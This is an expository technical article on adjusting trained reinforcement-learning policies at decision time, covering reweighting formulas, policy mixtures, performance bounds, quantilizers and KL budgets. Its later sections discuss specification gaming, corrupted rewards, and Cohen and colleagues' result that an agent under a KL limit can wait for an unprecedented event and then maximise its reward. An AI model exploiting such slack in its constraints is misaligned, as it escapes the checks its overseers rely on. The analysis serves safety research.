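# Adjusting a trained reinforcement-learning policy after training, without retraining it: methods and their limits

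## Adjusting a policy after training: the setting and the formula

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Developers who want different behaviour usually train the policy further. A post-hoc edit instead keeps the trained policy's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and changes how the system picks an action. The usual edit multiplies the policy's probabilities by a second set of numbers and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

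The formula for adjusting a trained policy fits on one line. Roboticists, language-model researchers and statisticians who combine forecasts all use it, mostly under different names, and their Greek letters often mean opposite things. A single number, the edit strength w, can replace those letters. At w = 0 the trained policy acts unchanged, and at w = 1 whatever is used to adjust it determines the action entirely.

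### States, actions and return

For a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, the *state* at each moment is everything the policy takes as input, such as the robot's location, its load and the people nearby. Each *action*, such as driving on or waiting, leads to a new state and a numerical reward. The designers might give 10 for a delivered parcel and subtract 1 for every second of travel. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one delivery run. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

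The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterward. An edit that changes the robot's later choices therefore also changes the Q-values of its current ones. The Q-values from training are those of the unedited policy, but they may still be a good guide if the edit is small.

### Why not just retrain?

Sometimes a trained policy can't be retrained. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, describe a policy that has already passed approval when its owner revises the objective. By then the training data may be unavailable, retraining may be too expensive, or any change to the policy may require a new round of validation. Changing a policy is even harder for people outside the team that trained it, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of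 data) typically needs the original parameters and training metrics as well as new data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, avoided this problem when they made GT Sophy, a champion-level agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, respect extra driving constraints. They used only its action probabilities and a separately learned model of the game's physics.

Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Portable Reward Tuning* that developers have to redo every task-specific fine-tuning each time they replace a large pretrained model with a newer one. They instead train a separate reward model once and use it to reweight the outputs of whichever pretrained model is current. They tried this on vision and language models.

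Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can also damage a policy. *Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general-purpose robot policy to new tasks using 50 demonstrations per task, none of which showed a robot recovering from a mistake. A conventionally fine-tuned copy overfitted to the demonstrations and failed in situations where the original policy, kept frozen and steered from outside, could still recover.

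The argument from approval is weaker if the inspector approved the system's behaviour rather than its parameter file, because an edited policy behaves differently and the approval doesn't cover the change. However, setting w to 0 restores the approved policy exactly, which further training can't guarantee.

### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Suppose the robot reaches a marked walkway with people on it. It can cut across, wait, or go round. Training rewarded speed, and the trained policy gives these three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The warehouse also has a reference policy fitted to recordings of human drivers. It gives the same actions probabilities of 0.001, 0.899 and 0.100.

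The standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the definition, which for two policies p and q in some fixed state is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

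The divergence depends on the order of its arguments, even though people call it a distance. It is about 5.9 nats from the trained policy to the reference and about 2.3 in the other direction. The 5.9 comes mainly from cutting across, which the trained policy does 900 times as often as the reference. That term contributes 0.90 × ln 900 ≈ 6.1, and the other two terms are slightly negative. So KL(p‖q) is large when p often does something that q rarely does, and infinite when q never does it.

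### A reference to move toward, or an anchor to stay near

The word "reference" covers two arrangements that call for opposite kinds of trust.

In the warehouse, the owner trusts the reference policy and worries that the robot learned something dangerous in training. The owner wants to pull the robot toward human habits, so a stronger edit should make it safer, provided the reference imitates people well.

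The racing agent is the reverse case, because the trained policy is worth keeping and serves as the *anchor*. A new score rates candidate actions and moves the agent away from its trained behavior, while a penalty limits how far it moves. The risk now comes from errors in the score, since a strong edit follows wrong ratings as closely as right ones.

Published work mixes the two vocabularies. In Lambert's account of training language models, the "reference model" is the anchor, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Ning and colleagues use "reference proxy" for a small copy of the frozen policy. Hossain and colleagues call the distribution that does the pulling a "prior", but Wang and colleagues use that word for the trained policy. To compare results, a reader has to check in each paper which distribution stays fixed at w = 0.

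### From a score to a formula

Start with the anchor. Let π be the trained policy and let s(a) be a score for each action in the current state. The aim is to find a new policy p with a high average score that stays close to π:

maximise Σ p(a) s(a) − β KL(p‖π).

The number β sets the price of moving away. To solve this, write out the KL divergence and collect the terms under one sum, which gives

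−β Σ p(a) [ln p(a) − ln (π(a) e^(s(a)/β))].

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the quantities π(a) e^(s(a)/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution,

p*(a) = π(a) e^(s(a)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*). Nothing in Z depends on p. The KL divergence cannot fall below zero, and reaches zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the best policy, and the only one. Lambert takes the same steps for language models, with whole responses in place of actions, and Chijiwa and colleagues state the result for each state and action separately.

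The edited policy is the anchor times the exponential of the score divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra β of score multiplies an action's weight by e, or about 2.7. If a scorer rates the warehouse robot's option of cutting across at −5 and the other two actions at 0, and β is 1, the chance of cutting across drops from 0.90 to about 0.06. Waiting remains nine times as likely as going round, because actions with equal scores keep their relative odds. This is an attraction of the formula, since it preserves the old policy's preferences where the scores give no reason to change them.

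An equivalent formulation uses an edit strength w and maximises w times the average score minus (1 − w) times the KL divergence, so that β = (1 − w)/w. At w = 0 the score has no effect. As w approaches 1, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring action among those to which the trained policy gives nonzero probability. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so w = 0.5 may be a mild edit under one scorer and a drastic one under another.

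If the score measures only the immediate reward, the edit does not account for anything that happens afterwards. A Q-value includes later rewards but, as already mentioned, is calculated as if the old policy will make the later choices. Wang and colleagues instead use planning, simulating many short sequences of actions and rating each sequence by the new reward it collects plus a weighted sum of ln π for its actions. They do not need to know the original reward, because ln π can stand in for it if training has produced a policy that gives better actions exponentially more probability. The corresponding difficulty in language models is that reweighting one word at a time differs from reweighting whole responses.

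Chijiwa and colleagues show that every fine-tuned version of a model corresponds to exactly one suitably normalised score, the logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. When that score is put into the formula with β = 1, the old probabilities cancel, leaving the fine-tuned model. An edit can therefore match any policy that retraining could produce, as long as that policy takes no action the anchor excludes. The hard part is finding the right score, and the formula does not provide a way to do that.

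### From two policies to a mixture

Now suppose there is no score, only the trained policy π and a trusted reference ρ. A natural compromise is the policy p with the smallest weighted sum of divergences:

minimise (1 − w) KL(p‖π) + w KL(p‖ρ).

The same trick works. The sum equals Σ p(a) [ln p(a) − ln (π(a)^(1−w) ρ(a)^w)]. Let c be the total of π(a)^(1−w) ρ(a)^w over all actions, and define

g(a) = π(a)^(1−w) ρ(a)^w / c.

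The objective is then KL(p‖g) − ln c, which is smallest when p = g, the *geometric mixture* of the two policies. Hossain and colleagues prove this for a frozen policy and acknowledge that it is a textbook result. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, states it as an identity for any number of distributions.

If we swap the order inside each divergence and minimise (1 − w) KL(π‖p) + w KL(ρ‖p), the solution changes to the *arithmetic mixture*, (1 − w)π + wρ, which is an ordinary weighted average. Sampling an action from it is equivalent to choosing one of the two policies at random at each step, π with probability 1 − w and ρ with probability w, and letting that policy act.

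The choice between the mixtures depends on which mistake should be penalized more heavily. Putting the new policy p first heavily penalizes it for doing things that one of the originals hardly ever does. Putting p second heavily penalizes it for leaving out things that one of the originals often does. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the geometric mixture to a logical AND and the arithmetic mixture to an OR. For a safety edit, the geometric mixture is usually the better choice, though it has drawbacks.

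With ln ρ as the score and the same w, the score formula gives a policy proportional to π(a) ρ(a)^(w/(1−w)), which is the geometric mixture raised to the power 1/(1 − w). Both rules rank the actions in the same order, but the score formula gives the top action a larger share of the probability. This changes the system's behavior if it samples its actions at random, but not if it always takes the most probable one.

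Robots often choose actions from a continuous range, such as how much force to apply at a joint, and the policy is then commonly a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean and a variance. The geometric mixture of two Gaussians is also a Gaussian. Hossain and colleagues give its mean as a weighted average of the two means, in which the Gaussian with less variance counts for more. If the trained policy has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reference has mean 1 and variance 0.25, the mixture at w = 0.5 has mean 0.8, which is closer to the reference's mean. The arithmetic mixture instead keeps both original Gaussians and draws each action from one of them.

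With the formulas in place, the coefficients in the literature translate as follows.

| Source | Coefficient | A large value means | Edit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | α | staying near the trained policy | w = 1 − α |
| Ning and colleagues | γ | moving toward the new behaviour | w = γ |
| Chijiwa and colleagues | λ (β above) | staying near the anchor | w = 1/(1 + λ) |

The γ in the table is not the discount factor. Ning and colleagues also allow it to exceed 1, which makes the edit overshoot the new policy.

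### The walkway, worked through

Back to the robot, with w = 0.5. At that strength the geometric mixture takes the square root of each product:

- cut across: √(0.90 × 0.001) = 0.030
- wait: √(0.09 × 0.899) ≈ 0.284
- go round: √(0.01 × 0.100) ≈ 0.032

These sum to about 0.346. Dividing by the sum gives (0.087, 0.822, 0.091). The arithmetic mixture averages each pair and gives (0.451, 0.495, 0.055), which adds up to 1.001 because of rounding.

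The two edits have the same nominal strength but lead to very different behavior. Under the arithmetic mixture, the robot still drives through the walkway 45% of the time, half the trained policy's 90%, even though the reference policy almost never does. A reference policy that never did would barely lower that figure further. Under the geometric mixture, the robot drives through the walkway less than 9% of the time.

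The gap exists at other strengths too:

| w | Cut across, geometric | Cut across, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 0.480 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.451 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The trained policy favours cutting across over waiting by 10 to 1, while the reference favours waiting by 899 to 1. The geometric mixture averages these odds on a logarithmic scale, so the reference's much longer odds outweigh the trained policy's, and the mixture strongly favours waiting. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the geometric and arithmetic rules as ways to pool forecasts from several experts, and makes the similar point that low probabilities affect the geometric result much more than the arithmetic one.

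The edited robot still cuts across with probability 0.087, which is 87 times the human drivers' 0.001. If it comes to that walkway ten times in a shift, and each choice is independent, the chance that it cuts across at least once is about 60%, against 1% for the reference policy. Part of this difference comes from the rescaling, which divides by 0.346 and nearly triples every weight. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that the divisor is never above one when the two policies are weighted equally, so rescaling can only raise probabilities, and it raises them most when the policies have little in common. This can happen even if the trained policy doesn't favour the action. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric mixture of (0.001, 0.999) with an indifferent (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.03, 0.97), so the first action becomes about thirty times as likely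 as under the cautious policy.

The geometric mixture is sensitive to very small probabilities in the reference policy. If the reference's probability of cutting across drops from 0.001 to 0.00001 and its other probabilities stay nearly the same, the geometric mixture's probability of that action falls from 0.087 to 0.009, while the arithmetic mixture's barely changes. This sensitivity is useful if people avoid the action because it is dangerous. But a policy fitted to recordings also gives tiny probabilities to harmless actions that happened not to come up, and a few hundred examples are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.00001. For the same reference probability, the geometric mixture suppresses an action just as strongly whether people avoid it or it is merely missing from the data.

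### Zero stays zero

If either policy gives an action probability zero, the geometric mixture does too, for every w strictly between 0 and 1, because one factor in the product is zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and counts the lack of it as a disadvantage of the arithmetic rule. An arithmetic mixture gives an action positive probability if either policy does, so an edit can bring back an action that the trained policy never took.

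The score formula has half of this property. It multiplies the anchor's probabilities by an exponential, which is always positive. An action with zero probability therefore stays at zero however high its score, and no finite score can reduce a positive probability to zero. Prohibiting an action requires a separate step that blocks it.

Support preservation means that an edited policy takes only actions from the original policy's support, the set of actions to which it gave non-zero probability. This is a useful guarantee for an approved policy, but it applies to only one choice at a time. An edited robot reaches only states that the original might have reached, but the original might have reached some of them only once in a million runs. An edit can make the robot routinely take a sequence of actions that were each permitted but that the original almost never took in sequence, in states that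 nobody tested.

The guarantee also means that reweighting cannot make the trained policy go round the walkway if it never does so already. If the trained policy always takes one fixed action, then for any w below 1 the geometric mixture either returns that same action or, if the reference excludes it, does not exist because every product is zero. The arithmetic mixture does not need the two distributions to overlap, as Vecer notes, and is defined for any pair.

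Exact zeros are rare in practice, because neural networks usually give every action some probability and a Gaussian never reaches zero. In principle, a high enough score can then make any action likely. An action with a probability of one in a million needs a score about 14β higher to become as likely as one that starts near certainty. But many edits only choose among a few candidates drawn from the policy, as in best-of-N, which takes the highest-scoring of N draws, so they cannot select an action that was not drawn. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) criticizes current robot steering methods in general for staying within the policy's own action distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) similarly concludes that exponentially reweighting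 a frozen generative model can keep or rebalance the kinds of output the model already has but cannot add new ones.

Ning and colleagues set out to get past this limit. Their robot policy generates each movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. They train two small networks, each about 1% of the size of the main one. The first, the "reference proxy", learns to imitate the frozen policy on the new task, and a copy of it, the "task proxy", then learns from demonstrations. At every refinement step the method adds the difference between the two to the frozen policy's output. In terms of probabilities this amounts to

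frozen policy × (task proxy / reference proxy)^γ,

rescaled. If the reference proxy were a perfect copy, the expression would reduce to the geometric mixture of the frozen policy and the task policy. Because the correction acts while the movement is still taking shape, it can lead the robot to movements that would practically never turn up among finished candidates. Average success over eight real and four simulated tasks rose by 55 percentage points, and the robot began to succeed at four real tasks that the frozen policy never completed. With ten trials per real task the individual figures are rough, but going from never to sometimes is hard to put down to noise on four tasks at once.

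This is consistent with support preservation, because the frozen policy gave those movements a very small but nonzero probability. The new ability came from collecting demonstrations and training two networks, while the policy itself stayed unchanged.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Machine learning researchers were multiplying distributions well before anyone applied the method to trained policies. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) proposed modeling complicated data by multiplying several simple models, called experts, and rescaling the result. Hinton argued that a product can be sharper than the models that go into it, while an average cannot. For example, one expert might assign high probability to sentences whose tenses agree, and another to sentences whose subject and verb agree. Only sentences acceptable to both keep a high probability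 in the product. A footnote adds that an expert need not be a probability distribution, as long as its values are positive. The exponential of a score is always positive, so the score formula is also a product of experts.

The idea reached reinforcement learning by 2013, when Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, looked for a better way to use human feedback. Earlier systems had turned a person's "right" or "wrong" into extra reward, which meant guessing how many points a "right" should be worth. Griffith and colleagues treated the labels as evidence about which action is best. If a person labels correctly with probability C, and an action has d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then the probability that the action is a good one is

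C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

With C = 0.8 and d = 2, this probability is about 0.94. Such probabilities form a feedback policy, which the learning agent multiplies by its own policy to choose actions.

They tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated feedback, so they could control how frequent and how accurate the labels were. On a scale where 0 is the unaided learner and 1 is the maximum, the product rule scored 0.77 in Pac-Man with perfect feedback, and converting the feedback into reward scored 0.54. When half of the actions were labelled and 80% of those labels were correct, the product rule scored only 0.13 in Pac-Man, while a rival method that adds a bonus to favoured actions scored 0.25. The product rule kept more of its advantage in Frogger.

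Policy shaping multiplies the two policies without weighting them by exponents that sum to one. For the walkway this would give (0.011, 0.977, 0.012), a much more concentrated distribution than the geometric mixture's. Multiplication is justified as the correct way to combine *independent* evidence. Independence is a reasonable assumption when a person watches an agent that learns by itself, but much less so when the reference and the trained policy come from the same data, because the product then counts the same evidence twice. Multiplying the trained policy by an exact copy of itself raises its probability of cutting across from 0.90 to 0.99 without any new evidence. The geometric mixture is the safer default after training because mixing a policy with itself leaves it unchanged.

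### What does not count as a post-hoc edit

Policy shaping is a forerunner of post-training adjustment rather than an example of it, because the agent is still learning while the feedback steers it. The same is true of *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), which uses the product to decide what an agent should explore during training. The feedback affects what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns, so there is no unedited policy to go back to when training ends.

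The KL penalty used in training language models is the more common source of confusion. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as of 2026, penalise the model during training for drifting from a fixed reference model. The objective is the one derived above, score minus β times KL divergence, and the ideal solution is the same reweighted distribution. But training approaches that solution by changing the parameters a little at a time, and may stop before reaching it. An edit computes the reweighting when the system acts, without changing the parameters. Later fine-tuning also counts as training, however light it is and however strong the penalty.

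In practice, an intervention counts as a post-hoc edit if switching it off restores the original policy exactly. The separately trained reward model of Chijiwa and colleagues and the two small networks of Ning and colleagues both pass this test, even though both had to be trained.

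## Proofs: limits on lost return and added harm

Switching off a post-hoc edit restores the original policy but doesn't undo what the system did while the edit was on, so an owner would want to know beforehand how much the edit could reduce return and how much more often it could cause harm. Both have provable limits. The limits on lost return are nearly useless at realistic settings. The limits on harm are more useful, but they weaken quickly over long sequences of decisions and assume the owner starts with a trustworthy distribution.

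### The performance difference lemma

The *advantage* A(s, a) of an action a in a state s is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. It measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average choice, if the policy makes all later choices. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own actions in every state.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in expected return J between any two policies. For a trained policy π and an edited policy p,

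J(p) − J(π) = [1/(1 − γ)] × (average advantage of p's actions, in the states p visits).

The advantages are those of π, and the average gives later steps less weight, according to the discount factor γ. If the edited policy's actions have an average advantage of −0.02 and γ is 0.99, the return falls by 2.

To prove this, let V(s) be the expected return of π from state s. On average, the advantage of an action equals the immediate reward, plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state. When we add up the discounted advantages over a run of the edited policy, each V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the total discounted reward of the run minus V of the starting state, which on average is J(p) − J(π).

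The lemma holds however p was produced, so it covers post-hoc edits as well as retrained policies. But it depends on the states p visits, and before deployment the owner has records only of the trained policy. From these, the owner can estimate the *one-step gain*, the average advantage of the edited policy's actions in the states the *trained* policy visits. This is the effect of applying the edit for one step and then switching it off. An edit that stays on gradually takes the system to other states.

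### The penalty for drift

Kakade and Langford wanted to improve a policy during training by repeatedly mixing in a little of a greedier one. Their update is an arithmetic mixture, so their bound also applies to an edit that lets a reference policy act with probability w. Let G be the average advantage of the reference's actions in the states the trained policy visits, and let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, that this average takes in any single state. Then

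J(mixture) − J(π) ≥ [w/(1 − γ)] × [G − 2wγε / (1 − γ(1 − w))].

The term after G is the drift penalty. It arises because the reference has acted at least once by step t with probability 1 − (1 − w)^t, and may have taken the system to a new state. For small w, the gain grows in proportion to w and the penalty in proportion to w², so a small enough edit with a positive G must help.

At γ = 0.99, the penalty reaches ε when w is about 0.01. G can never exceed ε, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement at edit strengths above about 1%. The bound is tight, since Kakade and Langford note that a two-state example attains it at every w.

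Hossain and colleagues state a more general version for their frozen policy and its geometric mixtures:

J(p) − J(π) ≥ (one-step gain)/(1 − γ) − [2γ/(1 − γ)²] × ε × δ.

Here δ is the largest *total variation* distance between the two policies in any state. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the amount of probability that the edit moves. At the warehouse walkway, the geometric mixture with w = 0.5 moves 0.81 of the probability.

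With γ = 0.99, the coefficient 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if δ is below about 0.005. Hossain and colleagues measured a δ near 1 for their simulated robots. At that value, the bound allows return to fall by up to 19,800ε when the one-step gain is zero, while the lemma alone limits the fall to ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε. Hossain and colleagues use the bound only as a qualitative description of the trade-off. Simulated walking robots do sometimes collapse after their policies are edited, but the bound can't be used to predict which edits will cause it.

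An example shows why some penalty for drift is unavoidable. Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point per step while it is running, so its return is 100 at γ = 0.99. A side aisle off its corridor ends at the edge of a loading dock. The trained policy enters the aisle about once in a million steps and then backs out without losing any return. An edit raises the chance of entering the aisle to 1% per step and makes the robot drive off the edge once it is there.

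The edited robot has only a 13% chance (0.99^200) of getting through 200 steps without making the fatal turn, and its discounted return drops from 100 to about 50. The trained policy's records don't show this harm. Turning into the aisle loses no return if the trained policy takes over afterwards, and the records contain almost no steps inside the aisle, so the one-step gain computed from them is about zero. The bound holds, but in the aisle ε is about 100 and δ is about 1, so it only limits the loss to roughly two million points.

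*LPPG-RL* (2025) gives a version of the limit that uses the average total variation over the states the trained policy visits, instead of the total variation at the worst state. The average is easier to measure because an owner can compute it from records but can't search every possible state for the worst one. In the example, the average is about 0.01, which lowers the limit to 19,800 points, still 198 times the robot's whole return.

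These guarantees also apply only to a single round of improvement. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out that a method inherits them if it estimates the current policy's Q-values once and makes one restrained update. The paper reports no known similar guarantee for methods that keep re-estimating the values of each new policy from old data. Reweighting a frozen policy by its own Q-values is a single round of improvement, so it can inherit the guarantees if the change is restrained.

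### Quantilizers: a cap on expected harm

A return adds good and bad outcomes together. Other proofs look only at harm, and these don't need advantages or Q-values at all.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It ranks a reference policy's actions by some score, keeps the highest-scoring actions that make up a fraction q of the policy's total probability, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best tenth of what the reference might do. With q = 1, it follows the reference, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the reference might take.

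Let ρ(a) be the reference's probability of action a, and let h(a) be the harm the action causes, which can be zero but not negative. Nobody needs to know h. Actions inside the top fraction get probability ρ(a)/q, and actions below it get zero. One action may straddle the boundary, and it gets whatever probability is left, which is at most ρ(a)/q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and

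Σ p(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [ρ(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) × Σ ρ(a) h(a).

Expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the limit holds even if the score ranks the most harmful action first, and the owner has to trust only the reference.

At the walkway, human drivers cut across with probability 0.001. If the score is speed, cutting across ranks first and waiting second. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then cuts across 1% of the time, 10 times as often as the drivers, and waits otherwise. The geometric mixture with w = 0.5 cuts across 87 times as often as the drivers, and its formula sets no limit on this ratio in advance.

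Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Since any single action could cause all the harm, a rule with this guarantee can't give any action a probability above ρ(a)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

The guarantee doesn't protect benefits. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions each do 1,000 units of unmeasured good, and the other half each do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. If the score happens to rank the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from those. Expected harm doubles from 500 to 1,000, as the theorem allows, but the good that used to offset it is gone. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the part of the goal missing from the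 score can only be negative, and reduces the demonstrators' return by k on average, it reduces the quantilizer's by at most k/q on average. If the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with deliberately incomplete scores. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents that maximised the score. They did clearly better than plain imitation in only one task, a hopping robot with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theorem's condition held. The pinball quantilizers were networks that approximated the ideal distribution from a few hundred recorded games, and the theorem doesn't cover that approximation error.

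The same argument also applies to post-hoc edits, with the trained policy as the reference. Best-of-N makes an action at most N times as likely, because the chance that an action appears among N draws is at most N times its chance in one draw. If the trained policy causes some harm in one choice out of 10,000, best-of-16 causes it in at most 16 out of 10,000, however bad the scorer is. If the scores are bounded, the score formula makes no action more than e^(Δ/β) times as likely, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and β sets the penalty for moving away from the trained policy. For Δ = 5 and β = 1, that factor is 148.

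### Many choices in a row

These factors each apply to a single choice. When a system quantilizes at every step, a sequence of T actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, the factor is 1,048,576.

This worst case is easy to construct. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions, the reference turns left or right with equal probability at each, and only one route ends at the edge of the dock. The reference follows that route about once in a million runs. If the score favours the fatal turn at each junction, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 follows the route every time. Best-of-2 sometimes draws the safe turn twice, so it follows the route in about 0.3% of runs, which is still more than 3,000 times as often as the reference.

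If the harm is a sum of separate small harms, and no choice affects the circumstances of the next, expected harm only doubles, however many steps there are. The factor of a million arises only when the harm depends on the combination of choices. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

One remedy is to make each step much milder. To keep the factor for a whole 20-step sequence at 2, q has to be about 0.966 at each step, so the quantilizer discards only the worst 3.4% of its options each time. Another remedy is to quantilize complete plans instead of single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for decision problems with a finite number of states and actions, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Applying it to a robot with continuous sensor readings would require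 some approximation.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) instead quantilize over states. Their agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. They assume a small fraction of states have corrupt rewards, such as being in a shower that short-circuits a cleaning robot's reward sensor. They also assume good states are plentiful, with at least 10% of states giving a true reward above 0.9 out of 1, at least 20% above 0.8, and so on.

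If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of all states pass it, and at most about 1 in 32 of those are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward. These are strong assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues concede that real environments seldom let an agent stay in any state it chooses.

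Randomness over actions also can't replace randomness over states. For example, one of 100 actions might lead to a good state while the other 99 lead to a state with a faulty sensor and no true reward. The softmax rule, which is the score formula with an anchor that treats all actions alike, ends up in the faulty state at least 99% of the time because so many actions lead there. An agent that randomizes over the two states instead goes to each half the time.

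### What a KL budget permits

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence from the edited policy to the original, instead of the ratio of probabilities. A KL limit controls only the average of the log ratio, so it can let rare events become much more likely than a limit on the ratio would.

Suppose some event has probability u under the original policy and p under the edited one. Lumping outcomes together can't increase a KL divergence, so with a total budget of B nats,

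p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − u)] ≤ B.

For B = 1 and u = 1/10,000, the largest p that satisfies this is a little over 15%. An edit reaches this figure if its scorer favours that event and is indifferent to everything else. Making the event rarer to begin with doesn't help much, because p can be as large as roughly B divided by ln(1/u), and the logarithm grows slowly. A quantilizer with q = 1/e, about 0.37, also stays within one nat of the original policy, but it allows far less:

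| Original chance of the event | Highest chance with a KL budget of one nat | Highest chance under a quantilizer with q = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.5% | 0.027% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.00000027% |

These figures apply to a single choice, or to a whole episode if the KL limit covers one. The KL divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an edit that adds 0.005 nats per step reaches one nat in 200 steps. An edit can also put all the allowed divergence into a single step and leave the policy unchanged at the others.

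Limiting total variation would be worse than limiting KL divergence. A total-variation limit of 0.15 allows an event's probability to reach 15% even if the original policy never causes it, whereas any finite KL limit would rule this out because the divergence would be infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that, even when the original policy is perfectly trustworthy, an agent that maximises a flawed reward under a total-variation limit makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the flawed reward.

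### An imitation is not the person it imitates

The main result of Cohen and colleagues concerns KL limits. It challenges the assumption, used throughout so far, that harm is rare in the distribution the edit starts from. People may rarely cause harm, but the system has only a model fitted to their behaviour.

Fitting the model makes the divergence from the people to the imitation small, and the KL budget makes the divergence from the agent to the imitation small. Safety depends on the divergence from the agent to the people. This can be large even when the other two are small because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not guarantee that two distributions near a third are near each other.

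For example, the human drivers never turn into the aisle, but the imitation, trained on limited data, does so with probability 1% at each step. The divergence from drivers to imitation is then −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, which is an excellent fit by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the drivers. If the turn is fatal, the agent has a 13% chance of surviving 200 steps.

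More data would shrink that 1%, at least in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it may not help much in unfamiliar ones. Their idealised imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded human actions, and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, formalises Occam's razor, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

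For any event that has never happened before and is easy to describe, each program that predicts human behaviour well has a slightly longer version. The longer program makes identical predictions until the event happens, then predicts whatever maximises the agent's reward. It needs L extra bits of code to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. Since the event has never happened, both programs fit the recorded actions equally well, so the longer one keeps at least 2^−L times the weight of the original. Summed over all programs, this means the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^−L to people starting to maximise the agent's reward when the event happens.

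An agent that waits for the event and then does exactly that therefore diverges from the imitator by at most L bits, or about 0.69L nats. This bound does not grow however long the agent goes on maximising, and it is the same even if the people would never have behaved that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no dataset contains.

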